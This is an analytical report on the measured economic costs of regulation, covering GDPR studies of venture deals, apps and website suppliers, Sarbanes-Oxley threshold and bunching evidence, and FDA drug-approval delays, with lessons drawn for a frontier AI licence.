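The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, two years after its adoption, for every digital business serving Europeans at once. This gives economists two advantages that research on American bank charters lacked: they know exactly when to look for the law's effects, and they can compare European firms with American ones, which had no general federal privacy law.

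The law covers any company, wherever it is based, that handles the personal data of people in the EU. Personal data includes the identifiers that websites use to recognise a returning browser. A company needs a legal basis for using such data, often the person's consent, and must not collect more than it needs. It must let people see, correct, erase and transfer their data, and it must report breaches promptly. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger.

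None of this amounts to a licence. A start-up can release an app without asking anyone, and a regulator steps in only afterwards.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose European start-ups close 100 investment deals a month before a law and 90 a month after it. The fall might have happened without the law. American start-ups, which the law does not cover, go from 200 deals a month to 220, a rise of 10%. If European deals would otherwise have grown at the same rate, they would have reached 110 a month, so the law's estimated effect is a loss of 20 deals a month, or 18%. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it compares the change in one group with the change in the other.

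The method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law and the law did not affect the comparison group. Suppose 10 of the 220 American deals happened only because investors had turned away from Europe. Without the law, American deals would have grown by 5%, to 210, and European deals by the same percentage, to 105. The true loss is then 15 deals, or 14%, and the estimate of 18% is too high. If the law had hurt American start-ups as well, the estimate would be too low.

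### Venture investment

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares venture deals in the EU and the US between July 2017 and September 2018. After the GDPR took effect, EU ventures closed 17.6% fewer deals a week, relative to American ones, and raised 39.6% less per deal. The effects were most pervasive among ventures less than three years old. But the data end four months after the law took effect, so some of the missing deals may only have been delayed.

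In a later paper covering 2014 to 2019, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) separated American investors from European ones. They found that EU deals with an American lead investor fell by 20.6% relative to the comparison group. Deals with a European lead fell by 13%, but that estimate was only borderline statistically significant. They detected no effect from the law's adoption in 2016.

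American-led deals fell by about 25% for ventures that depended on data and 15% for others. They also fell more for ventures that had never raised money than for repeat investments by the same backer. This pattern makes the law a more likely cause, because investors who had lost interest in Europe as a whole would have had less reason to avoid data businesses in particular.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The comparison group for American-led deals in Europe is European-led deals in the United States, which the GDPR may also have affected. European investors who saw fewer good prospects at home may have invested more in the United States, which would inflate the estimate.

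Jia and colleagues calculate that the EU lost more than $1.58 billion a year in deals involving American investors, though the underlying estimate is again of borderline statistical significance. The worldwide loss was probably smaller, because American investors were backing more ventures at home over the same period, and some of the money may have moved there.

### A third of the apps in Google's store

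The largest estimate of the GDPR's cost concerns smartphone apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of apps available grew from 2.1 million to 2.8 million by the end of 2017, then fell by about a third in a year. Around 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the law took effect. The number of new apps fell by 47%.

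They also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had developed an app but decided not to launch it. The survey did not include developers who had already given up.

The apps that left had few users and together held about 3.3% of the market. Janßen and colleagues accept that losing them may have done users little harm, and base their estimate of the loss on the apps that never appeared.

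### From missing apps to lost value

Losing new apps does more harm if developers can't predict which apps will succeed, because halving the number of new apps then also halves the number of hits. If developers could predict success, higher costs would deter only the apps that hardly anyone would have used. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps fell by 47.2% and their share of total usage fell almost as much, by 45.3%. For their main estimate, they therefore assumed that success is completely unpredictable.

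They next estimated how readily users replace one app with another. Their measure, σ, ranges from 0 if apps are as distinct as the model allows to 1 if apps are interchangeable, and they estimated it at 0.361. They then randomly deleted 47.2% of the apps available in the second quarter of 2017 and recalculated consumer surplus. The surplus fell by an average of 32% over 500 such draws.

The result can be roughly checked by hand. It follows from their model that if a share s of the apps survives a random cull, the proportion of consumer surplus lost is at most about

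1 − s^(1 − σ)

With s at 0.528 and σ at 0.361, this gives a loss of 33.5%, close to the simulated figure. The loss is smaller than the 47.2% cut in apps because users switch to similar ones, and it would be zero if apps were interchangeable.

The 32% loss is a long-run estimate and occurs in full only once every app on sale dates from the years of low entry. It depends heavily on the assumptions. With σ at 0.75, the loss is about 13%. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, somewhat less than entry as a whole, which suggests that developers can predict success a little. Allowing for this ability to predict success reduces the loss to 17.5%.

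Some of the missing apps may not have been worth making. A new app can make money mainly by taking users from other apps, in which case society gains little for the cost of developing it. Janßen and colleagues calculate that there were too many new apps before the GDPR if the true consumer surplus was less than 28% of their estimate, and they have little confidence in the estimate's dollar value.

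### Whether Google removed the apps

The app study has no usable comparison group, so its estimates compare outcomes before and after the GDPR without subtracting the change in an unaffected group. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers left the store. Among developers in six countries outside the EU, including India, Israel and Japan, the share ranged from 38% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign that the law affected developers everywhere, but a cause unrelated to Europe could have produced the same figures.

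Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argue that Google removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, then carried out its first large purge of outdated apps. Its store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018, and about half a million more by the end of April, weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and the number in its store stayed the same between the first and second quarters of 2018.

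These dates cast serious doubt on the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of all apps. Janßen and colleagues' own theory implies that developers should have kept their existing apps on sale until the law applied. Apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave as those that did not. That is consistent with an effect of the GDPR, but Google was also removing apps that took such data without a privacy policy.

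Google's purge explains the fall in new apps less well, because entry also halved in Apple's store. But Europe provided less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue and less than 11% of Apple's, so the law would have needed an unusually large effect outside Europe to halve entry worldwide. Entry also kept falling, from roughly 200,000 new apps a quarter in Google's store before the GDPR to 100,000 by late 2018 and 60,000 in 2020. A one-time rise in costs should lower entry and then leave it steady, so something else was probably discouraging developers too.

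The survey is good evidence that the GDPR stopped some apps. But the 32% loss is calculated on the assumption that the GDPR caused the whole fall in entry. If it caused half, the formula above gives a loss of at most 16%.

### The missing price of privacy

The 32% estimate also excludes users' privacy gains. Janßen and colleagues tried to include them, but people in their data seemed to prefer apps that asked for more sensitive permissions, perhaps because those apps could do more. They made a rough comparison instead. The average app asked for 1.42 sensitive permissions before the law and 1.32 after it, and earlier studies valued avoiding one permission at between $0.25 and $2.50 a year. For someone with 45 apps, the privacy gain is worth between $1.13 and $11.25 a year, less than the estimated annual loss of $28.74 per user.

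At the lower loss of 17.5%, the cost falls to about $16 per user, not far above the top of that range. The comparison also leaves out any benefit from better security, the right to have data erased, or the law's effects outside apps. We therefore can't tell from this evidence whether the GDPR was worthwhile, even for app users.

### Websites and their suppliers

Most websites rely on outside companies for advertising, video hosting or visitor statistics. A visitor's browser connects to these suppliers directly, so researchers can count them. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned more than 27,000 popular sites 14 times in 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France. One week after the GDPR took effect, the average site had cut its suppliers from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so market concentration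 rose by 17%. Most of this increase came from Google and Facebook gaining relative to the others.

A site that shares personal data with a careless supplier runs a legal risk, and a well-known supplier may look safer. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration did not depend on whether a site asked its visitors for consent, which suggests that the sites, not their visitors, chose the suppliers. This route to entrenchment differs from high fixed costs, because a small supplier could comply fully and still lose customers who were unsure that it had.

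Most of the measured effects shrank with time:

| Measure | Soon after May 2018 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| EU deals involving American investors | Up to 26% fewer | About 15% fewer by the end of 2019 |
| Suppliers per website | 15% fewer | Back to the old level by the end of 2018 |
| Advertising suppliers per website | 24% fewer | 6% fewer at the end of 2018 |
| Concentration among all suppliers | 17% higher | Back to the old level by the end of 2018 |
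| Concentration among advertising suppliers | 25% higher | 6% higher at the end of 2018 |

Investors adapted partly by sharing deals. American investors more often joined funding rounds led by European investors, who presumably understood the law better.

Weak enforcement probably explains some of the recovery among websites. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until December 2020, and the effect lasted longest in advertising, which they had watched most closely. The average number of suppliers per website was also growing before the law, by about 6% a year. In the last scan of 2018, about half a year after the GDPR took effect, the average was 2.3% higher than before, slightly less than the 3% that such growth would have produced. Little of the overall effect seems to have survived until then, although stricter enforcement might have made it last.

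### The amendments of 2025–26

The EU is now trying to make the law cheaper to follow. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) gives the advertised saving as €5 billion by 2029. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they would keep the existing definition of personal data, make it easier to train AI on such data and change the rules on cookies. They must still negotiate with the European Parliament.

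Turki (2026) notes in *Digitaler Omnibus* that the Commission made the proposal without a comprehensive impact assessment. Savings in compliance costs cover only direct costs, so they exclude any gain from new apps or investment and any loss of privacy. If the amendments pass, researchers could test the earlier findings in reverse by looking for a recovery in European deals relative to American ones. The AI boom would make that comparison difficult because it has changed venture investment on both continents.

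### A rule for a handful of developers

The fall in new apps after the GDPR is a poor guide to the effects of a frontier AI licence. Many app makers earn almost nothing, so a few days of legal work can be enough to make them give up. A licence limited to a handful of frontier developers would not cover such firms unless its threshold stayed fixed while training got cheaper.

On the other hand, losing one developer out of six matters far more than losing one app out of millions. If the six were equally good and as distinct as apps (σ of 0.361), the formula gives a loss of consumer surplus of up to 11%, or up to 4.5% if they were closer substitutes (σ of 0.75). These figures are only illustrative, since σ for AI models could be quite different. But the point about unpredictability still applies. A licence that had deterred OpenAI in 2017, when Google seemed sure to win, would have removed a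 future leader without anybody knowing it.

The findings on suppliers suggest that exempting small AI developers from a licence would not fully protect them. A hospital or bank might insist on a licensed model even where the law allowed an unlicensed one, much as websites kept the suppliers they thought safest after the GDPR. Publishing clear tests before the rule took effect would reduce this caution and might also reassure investors, who were unsure in 2018 what counted as compliance.

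The investment studies are also relevant to relocation. The GDPR covers foreign companies that serve Europeans, much as Anderljung and colleagues suggested for an AI licence, yet American investors still retreated from European ventures. A young European firm may have nearly all its customers at home, while an American one can put off serving Europe until it is larger. Frontier developers sell worldwide almost from the start, so covering foreign companies is more promising in their case.

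Large penalties may deter companies from serving a small market. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with few European visitors cut more suppliers than those with many, perhaps because the GDPR's fines depend on worldwide revenue. An AI developer facing such fines in a country that provides 1% of its sales might release its models there late or not at all.

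## Sarbanes-Oxley: how fixed compliance costs fall on small firms

Studies of investment under the GDPR compared European firms with American ones. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American law on company accounts, allows a closer comparison. Its most expensive requirement came to apply only to companies above a certain size, so companies just above the threshold can be compared with very similar ones just below it.

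Congress passed the Act after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 covers internal controls, the checks that catch errors and fraud in a company's books, such as a rule that whoever orders goods may not also approve the payment. Section 404 has two parts, according to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office. Under Section 404(a), managers must assess these controls every year. Under Section 404(b), an outside auditor must test the controls and vouch for the managers' assessment.

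The threshold is a "public float" of $75 million, which is the market value of the shares held by outside investors rather than by directors and others who control the company. Companies above the threshold had to comply from late 2004. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, repeatedly postponed the deadline for those below it, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's part of the requirement.

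### Companies on either side of $75 million

Larger companies pay higher audit fees under any law, but without Section 404, fees should not jump at a float of exactly $75 million. Suppose companies with a float of $74 million pay $400,000, those with $76 million pay $800,000, and each extra $1 million of float normally adds $5,000. Size then accounts for $10,000 of the difference, and Section 404 for the other $390,000. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

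Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the $75 million threshold as a natural experiment, along with a $700 million threshold for foreign companies. Audit fees doubled in the first year for small companies that had to comply. These companies also reported profits more cautiously, as the law's supporters would have hoped. Iliev concludes that, on balance, compliance reduced the market value of small companies.

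The fall in market value is more informative than the rise in fees because share prices also reflect the time managers spend on compliance and any benefit investors expect from more reliable accounts. Investors apparently thought the costs to these companies exceeded the benefits. But first-year costs were unusually high because few auditors yet knew the new rules.

Small companies also paid more in proportion to their size. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* gives median audit fees as a percentage of revenue in 2004:

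| Company's market value | No internal-control report | With internal-control report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $75 million | 0.79% | 1.14% | 0.35 points |
| $75–250 million | 0.35% | 0.56% | 0.21 points |
| $500–700 million | 0.20% | 0.30% | 0.10 points |
| Over $1 billion | 0.07% | 0.13% | 0.06 points |

The difference for the smallest companies was about six times the difference for the largest. But these are simple comparisons, and companies that filed reports may have differed in other ways from those that did not.

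### Companies that stayed small on purpose

Regression discontinuity can mislead if companies choose which side of the threshold to be on, and some did. The SEC measured float on one day each year, the last business day of the second fiscal quarter. Until December 2005, a company that crossed the threshold could go back only if both its revenue and its float were below $25 million for two years in a row. Companies with a float below $75 million therefore had a strong reason to stay there, while those slightly above it had little reason to shrink.

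Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) used this asymmetry in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*. Their difference-in-differences analysis compared companies below the threshold with companies that had already crossed it, all with market values of up to $150 million. From 1999–2001 to 2003–05, the probability of being under $75 million a year later rose by 8.5 percentage points more for companies below the threshold than for the others.

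Gao and colleagues also found how companies stayed below the threshold. Those with floats of at least $45 million, which were most at risk of crossing it, cut investment by 3.3% of their total assets relative to smaller exempt companies. They also reduced the number of shares held by outsiders by about 4% and were more likely to pay cash to shareholders. Some tactics seem to have been aimed at the day their float was measured. In the quarter before that day, the share of bad news in exempt companies' announcements was 29 percentage points higher than the comparison group would suggest, although this result rests on only 175 observations. Exempt companies were also less likely to report rising profits that quarter, and their profits tended to recover in the next.

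The lost investment is an indirect cost. But managers may have their own reasons to keep auditors away, so avoidance does not prove that the rule was bad for shareholders. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* found that companies with more powerful chief executives were more likely to avoid the rule. At those companies, the rule might have constrained people who needed more oversight.

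### How bunching reveals a cost

Companies' own estimates of what a rule costs are unreliable. In one survey, companies with floats of about $75 million estimated that filing their reports 10 to 15 days sooner would cost anywhere from $12,500 to $5 million. In *Regulatory costs of being public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) instead estimated costs from "bunching", the crowding of companies just below a threshold. They studied the $75 million threshold and two others, at $25 million and $700 million, below which companies could disclose less or, if newly listed, skip the auditor's test.

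The method has three steps, which are easiest to follow with invented numbers:

1. Find the largest company that shrank to avoid the rule. Suppose there would normally be four companies for every $1 million of float, but 100 more than expected are just below $75 million. They must have come from above the threshold. At four per $1 million, 100 companies would have filled the range from $75 million to $100 million, so the largest would have had a float of $100 million.
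2. Treat this company as indifferent between shrinking and complying. If shrinking had been clearly cheaper for it, slightly larger companies would have shrunk too. The rule must therefore cost it about as much as cutting its float by $25 million.
3. Put a price on that cut. Ewens and colleagues found that companies mainly replaced shares with debt, so they used earlier research on the cost of having too much debt.

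In their formula, if companies are otherwise alike, the cost of shrinking is proportional to

(z − T)² / z

where z is the float a company would choose without the rule and T is the threshold. Suppose the company that would have had $100 million loses $120,000 a year by shrinking to $75 million. The rule then costs it $120,000 a year as well. A company that would have had $80 million loses only $6,000 by shrinking, so it shrinks. One that would have had $150 million would lose $720,000, so it complies.

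Companies do not land exactly on the threshold, because share prices move, so Ewens and colleagues compared the whole distribution of floats with the distribution in years when the threshold did not apply. They found no bunching in those years, or around arbitrary values with no regulatory meaning.

Ewens and colleagues estimate that the rules cost companies near the thresholds between 1.2% and 1.8% of their market value. This is the present value of all future compliance costs, minus any benefits to the company itself. For the median American public company, they estimate the total at 4.3%, but different assumptions give 2.1% to 6.3%. The median company is not near a threshold, so this estimate also depends on how much of the cost is fixed.

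Gao and colleagues found that avoidance reduced investment substantially, while Ewens and colleagues found no significant change in investment among companies very near the three thresholds. Both results could be right, because Ewens and colleagues covered a longer period and looked only at those companies. If the Ewens result is more typical, most of the harm came from awkward financing, which is less serious than abandoned projects.

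Section 404 is expensive enough to make companies rearrange their finances, but it appears to have had little effect on how many go public. Cunningham (2025) told Congress that the number of public companies had fallen by almost half since the Act and that Section 404(b) was one of the causes. Ewens and colleagues studied 21,066 companies backed by venture capital, of which an average of 0.95% had gone public each year since 2000. They estimate that the figure would have been 0.96% without Sarbanes-Oxley, partly because many of these companies were small enough to be exempt. Removing all the regulatory costs they measured would have raised it to 1.4%, so those costs explain only 7.4% of the decline since before 2000.

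### French firms with 49 employees

French firms face many additional labour regulations once they have 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) asked whether these regulations discourage innovation as well as hiring. They studied patent applications by more than 150,000 firms between 1994 and 2007, according to ITIF (2021), an American technology think tank.

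Firms with just under 50 employees are less likely to innovate than those slightly smaller. This could mean that less ambitious firms stay at that size, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at how firms responded when demand for their products rose for reasons outside their control. Firms usually respond by innovating more, but those just below the threshold responded much less, which is better evidence that the regulations were the cause.

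In their working paper, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the regulations reduced innovation across the French economy by about 5.4% and did harm equivalent to losing 2.2% of consumption. About four-fifths of this came from firms innovating less, and the rest from lower entry and a shift towards smaller firms. These national figures rely on a model of how innovation makes firms grow, so they are less certain than the dip just below 50 employees.

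The harm was confined to incremental innovation. Suppose crossing the threshold costs a firm €40,000 a year. The firm would not pursue an improvement worth €30,000 a year if it needed a fiftieth employee to sell it, but it would still pursue a breakthrough worth €1 million. According to a summary published by the Cato Institute, a firm that innovates despite the threshold has reason to aim well beyond it. An AI licence might similarly discourage a follower's modest improvements more than an attempt to overtake the leaders, if investors would still fund the attempt.

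### Why middle-sized firms can have the highest burden

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) found that middle-sized firms spend the largest share of their wage bill on compliance work. If compliance costs were fixed and every rule applied to every firm, the smallest firms would spend the largest share. The paper estimated the share from detailed data on the occupations in American workplaces and the tasks that each occupation involves. The average between 2002 and 2014 was 1.3% to 3.3%, depending on how broadly the paper defined compliance work. According to the published version by Trebbi and Zhang, the share was about 47% higher at firms with around 500 employees than at the smallest firms.

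Exemptions can produce this pattern even when costs are largely fixed. Suppose a full set of rules costs each firm $75,000 a year plus 1.5% of payroll, but small firms follow only a few basic rules:

| Firm | Payroll | Compliance cost | Share of payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 employees, mostly exempt | $1 million | $12,000 | 1.2% |
| 500 employees | $25 million | $450,000 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 employees | $500 million | $7,575,000 | 1.5% |

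Without its exemptions, the smallest firm would pay $90,000, or 9% of its payroll. The middle-sized firm is large enough to be subject to every rule but too small to spread the fixed cost as thinly as the largest firm. The national pattern is therefore compatible with the Sarbanes-Oxley results, which concern small companies that do have to comply.

The data may also understate the burden on small firms, because they exclude work done by outside accountants and lawyers. In a Cato Institute summary, Trebbi and colleagues reply that outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. But these are industry averages, and a firm with ten employees is more likely than a bank to leave its compliance to an outside accountant.

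### Falling costs and the benefits to investors

The cost of Section 404 seems to have fallen since its first years. GAO cites a study of 2004–07 in which audit fees rose more than 50% in the year a company became subject to the auditor's test. In GAO's sample of 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023, the median increase was $219,000, or 13%. Regulators had simplified the audit standard in 2007, and auditors and managers had gained experience. Companies also largely stopped bunching below $75 million after 2009, even though the exemption had just become permanent.

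Only part of the fall from 50% to 13% is a real saving. Since 2020, companies with floats below $700 million have also been exempt if their revenue is under $100 million. Companies therefore tend to be larger when they lose the exemption, so the same extra work is a smaller share of their audit fees. Losing the exemption would still be expensive for some small companies. One biotechnology company told GAO that it would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

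The benefits of the auditor's test are harder to measure. Between 2014 and 2016, an average of 2.5% of small exempt companies had to make a material correction to their accounts each year, compared with 2.7% of middle-sized companies, which had to undergo the test. This gives no sign that the exemption made accounts less reliable, but larger companies have more complicated accounts and might have made more corrections without the test. Among newly listed companies with a temporary exemption, the rate was 4%, perhaps because they were younger. The test also misses many problems. In one study cited by GAO, auditors had warned of weak controls at only 34% of the companies that later corrected their accounts.

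Some of the benefit goes to the companies themselves. Investors pay less for a company's shares when they distrust its accounts, and GAO cites research finding that newly listed companies with lighter disclosure duties sold their shares at a larger discount. *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of the first decade of research, found that financial reporting had apparently improved, but that the evidence that the Act was responsible was weak and the Act's overall effect on society was still uncertain.

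In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting many more companies from the auditor's test. Only companies with a float of at least $2 billion would have to undergo it, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*. A company would have to reach that level two years in a row, based on its average share price over ten trading days, so the tactics that Gao and colleagues found would be less effective. About 81% of public companies would be exempt, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions*.

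Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objects that Congress meant the exemption for newly listed companies to be temporary, whereas the proposal would make lighter rules the permanent default. Umesh (2026) reports in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* that accounting firms, with more than $400 million in fees at stake, are also resisting. This suggests that compliance rules can create a lobby for keeping them, and an AI licence that required outside testing would give testing companies a similar reason to defend it.

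### What happens far from the threshold

Threshold studies are good at measuring what a rule costs companies near the threshold, but much less informative about larger companies, where the benefits may be greatest. Preventing one fraud at a company the size of Enron or WorldCom could be worth more than years of audit fees, but comparing companies with floats of $74 million and $76 million can't show how likely such a fraud is.

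These comparisons also miss effects shared by companies above and below the threshold. When the first companies had to comply, auditors became scarce, which could have raised fees for exempt companies too. If the law made investors trust the whole stock market more, exempt companies would have benefited as well. The comparisons leave out companies that were never started, such as one whose founder gave up because they expected to reach the threshold in five years.

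Frontier AI has too few developers for a study of this kind, but the bunching estimates give a rough idea of when a licence would be a serious burden. Companies were willing to distort their finances to avoid rules costing 1.2% to 1.8% of their market value. A $50 million licence would cost the same share for a developer worth between $2.8 billion and $4.2 billion. Smaller developers would have more reason to avoid it, and a developer that needed a new licence for every model would face the same burden even if it were worth much more.

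## Drug and device approval: what delay costs and what review prevents

Drug approval is a much closer parallel to model approval than Sarbanes-Oxley is, because an American drug company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and patients have to wait as well. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a company can keep trading while its auditors test its controls. Economists have studied the costs of drug approval for over fifty years.

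### How a drug gets approved

In 1937, more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze. Its maker had tested it only for flavour, appearance and smell. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an approval system for frontier AI like the one for drugs, describes how the deaths led Congress to require evidence of safety before a new drug went on sale. Under the 1938 law, the FDA had 60 days to reject a drug, and if it did nothing, the company could sell the drug.

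The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 ended this automatic approval and required companies to prove that a drug works as well as that it is safe. Since then, approval has had four main steps:

1. The company tests the compound on animals, then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials.
2. It tests the drug on people, usually in three phases. A small trial checks safety, a larger one looks for signs that the drug works, and the last compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in hundreds or thousands of patients.
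3. It applies for approval, and FDA staff review the evidence.
4. If the FDA agrees, the company may sell the drug for the approved use.

*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) cites estimates that about one in three drugs entering human trials reached the market in the 1950s, but fewer than one in ten did by the 1970s.

A reviewer can err by approving a harmful or useless drug or by holding back a good one. Both errors can kill people, but when a patient dies for lack of an unapproved drug, the death is rarely recorded as one the FDA caused.

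The sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, shows what review can prevent. Britain had no safety review before sale, and thalidomide harmed many children there. In the United States, the FDA's Frances Kelsey rejected the application, and the drug caused only 17 abnormal births. The disaster abroad prompted Congress to require proof of efficacy in 1962, but Kelsey had acted under the 1938 safety law. Thalidomide is therefore strong evidence for checking safety before sale, but not for requiring proof of efficacy.

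### The fall in new drugs after 1962

Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the amendments' cost in 1973. An average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs whose active compound nobody had sold before) reached the American market each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman fitted a model of the demand for drugs to data from 1948 to 1962, then used it to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendments. He attributed the entire shortfall to the amendments. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, he also found that the amendments doubled the cost of developing a drug and had a net cost of $300–400 million a year in preventable sickness and death.

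If anything besides regulation reduced the number of new drugs after 1962, Peltzman's method counts that reduction as an effect of regulation. His critics offered several other explanations for the decline.

The evidence is against the FDA's argument that the missing drugs were mostly unimportant and that the number of significant ones had stayed about the same. Peltzman checked the judgments of three groups of experts, including hospitals and the American Medical Association, and found that both before and after 1962, fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective. Sales figures also suggest that useful drugs disappeared. Between 1957–61 and 1967–71, the number of new chemical entities fell by 67%, and their share of prescription drug sales fell from 20% to 5.5%. If only bad drugs had disappeared, the share should have fallen much less, unless doctors had been prescribing bad drugs as readily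 as good ones.

Critics had a stronger argument that the decline began before 1962. Drug research was already becoming less productive, although the number of new drugs was not yet falling on average. Grabowski and colleagues estimate that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell by about 10% a year between 1954 and 1960. Peltzman's model included only demand, so it could not allow for this fall in productivity.

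Thalidomide had also made doctors and drug companies more cautious. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing" for a couple of years.

### Britain and the drug lag

The number of new drugs fell in Britain too, which an FDA commissioner took as a sign that scientists everywhere were running out of easy discoveries. But many of Britain's new drugs came from American laboratories, so American regulation could have reduced the British total. Grabowski and colleagues therefore counted only the drugs that each country had discovered itself, and divided the number by its spending on research:

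| New drugs per unit of research spending (1966–70 = 100) | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

Britain introduced a safety review in 1963 but did not require proof of efficacy until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell by a factor of 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. If the British fall reflects every cause except American regulation, American regulation accounts for the remaining factor of 2.1. More detailed models gave a range of 1.8 to 2.3, implying that the amendments roughly doubled the cost of a new drug and accounted for more than a third of the total increase over the period.

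Grabowski and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that would make this estimate too low. For example, they assumed that Britain's own safety review had no effect on research there. British research productivity also fell faster than American research productivity once Britain began to require proof of efficacy, which is further evidence that such rules reduce productivity. But they had only two years of British data from before 1962. Peltzman was probably right that regulation had a large effect but wrong to blame it for the whole decline.

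Patients also waited longer for the drugs that did appear. The average FDA review grew from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. American companies had usually launched their drugs at home first, but increasingly they started in Britain, and critics began to complain of a "drug lag". The lag had one benefit for Americans, since doctors could learn about a drug's side effects from British patients before anyone in the United States took it.

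### Faster reviews after 1992

Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 to shorten the wait for approval by giving the FDA more money. Companies pay a fee with each application, and in return the agency aims to decide on most new drugs within six to ten months.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster reviews under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act and its renewals were worth $7–11 billion to drug companies and $7–20 billion to consumers. They converted the total of $14–31 billion into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life. They called this an extreme upper bound because they attributed every safety withdrawal since the Act began to the Act and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

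The life-years gained are converted from dollars, at an implied rate of $100,000 per life-year, rather than counted from patients who lived longer. The dollars include companies' profits as well as consumers' gains. Extra profit from selling a drug sooner can be a gain to society, but it is not a gain in health. Consumers' share alone comes to 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, still more than the 56,000 lost.

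The 56,000 was not really an upper bound, however, because it relied on side effects that people had reported to the FDA, and most go unreported. The arthritis drug Vioxx, on sale from 1999 to 2004, increased the risk of heart attacks. The reports attributed 1,349 deaths to it. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues instead compared patients of a Californian health plan who took Vioxx with those who took similar painkillers. They estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks across the country, 44% of them fatal. At about 16 years of life lost per death, that amounts to between 630,000 and a million life-years, several times the Act's estimated gain to consumers. (Another FDA official dismissed these deaths as the product of a mathematical model.)

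Whether more than a decade of faster reviews did more good than harm depends mostly on how much of the harm from Vioxx they caused. That is unclear, because the FDA might have approved Vioxx anyway. If the Act brought the drug to market a year sooner and did not affect when it was withdrawn, the Act was responsible for about a fifth of the harm, or 125,000 to 200,000 life-years, roughly what consumers gained. If a slower review would have found the problem and kept Vioxx off the market, the Act did much more harm than good.

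Speeding up the approval of generic drugs is less risky, because patients have already used the original for years. *Peltzman Revisited*, by the economist Casey Mulligan, reports that many more manufacturers entered the market and prices dropped after Congress renewed the fee programme for generics in 2017 and regulatory barriers fell. Mulligan estimates that the benefit to consumers outweighs the harm to innovation from tougher competition.

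### How strict the test should be

Even a well-run trial can give the wrong answer by chance. A standard trial gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing and a drug that works an 80% chance. Suppose companies test 100 drugs, half of which work. On average, about one useless drug will pass and ten good ones will fail. If the FDA relaxed the threshold so that a useless drug had about an 8% chance of passing, four useless drugs would pass and four good ones would fail. The looser test approves six more good drugs and about three more useless ones, which is an improvement unless approving a useless drug does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a good one.

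Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, used this reasoning to calculate the best threshold for 25 of the deadliest diseases. In simplified form, they minimised

(1 − q) × α × A + q × β × B

where q is the chance that the drug works, α is the chance that a useless drug passes, β is the chance that a good drug fails, and A and B are the harm done by each error. They estimated the harm from data on how much death and disability each disease causes in the United States. Their full calculation also chooses the size of the trial and counts the patients who receive an ineffective treatment during it.

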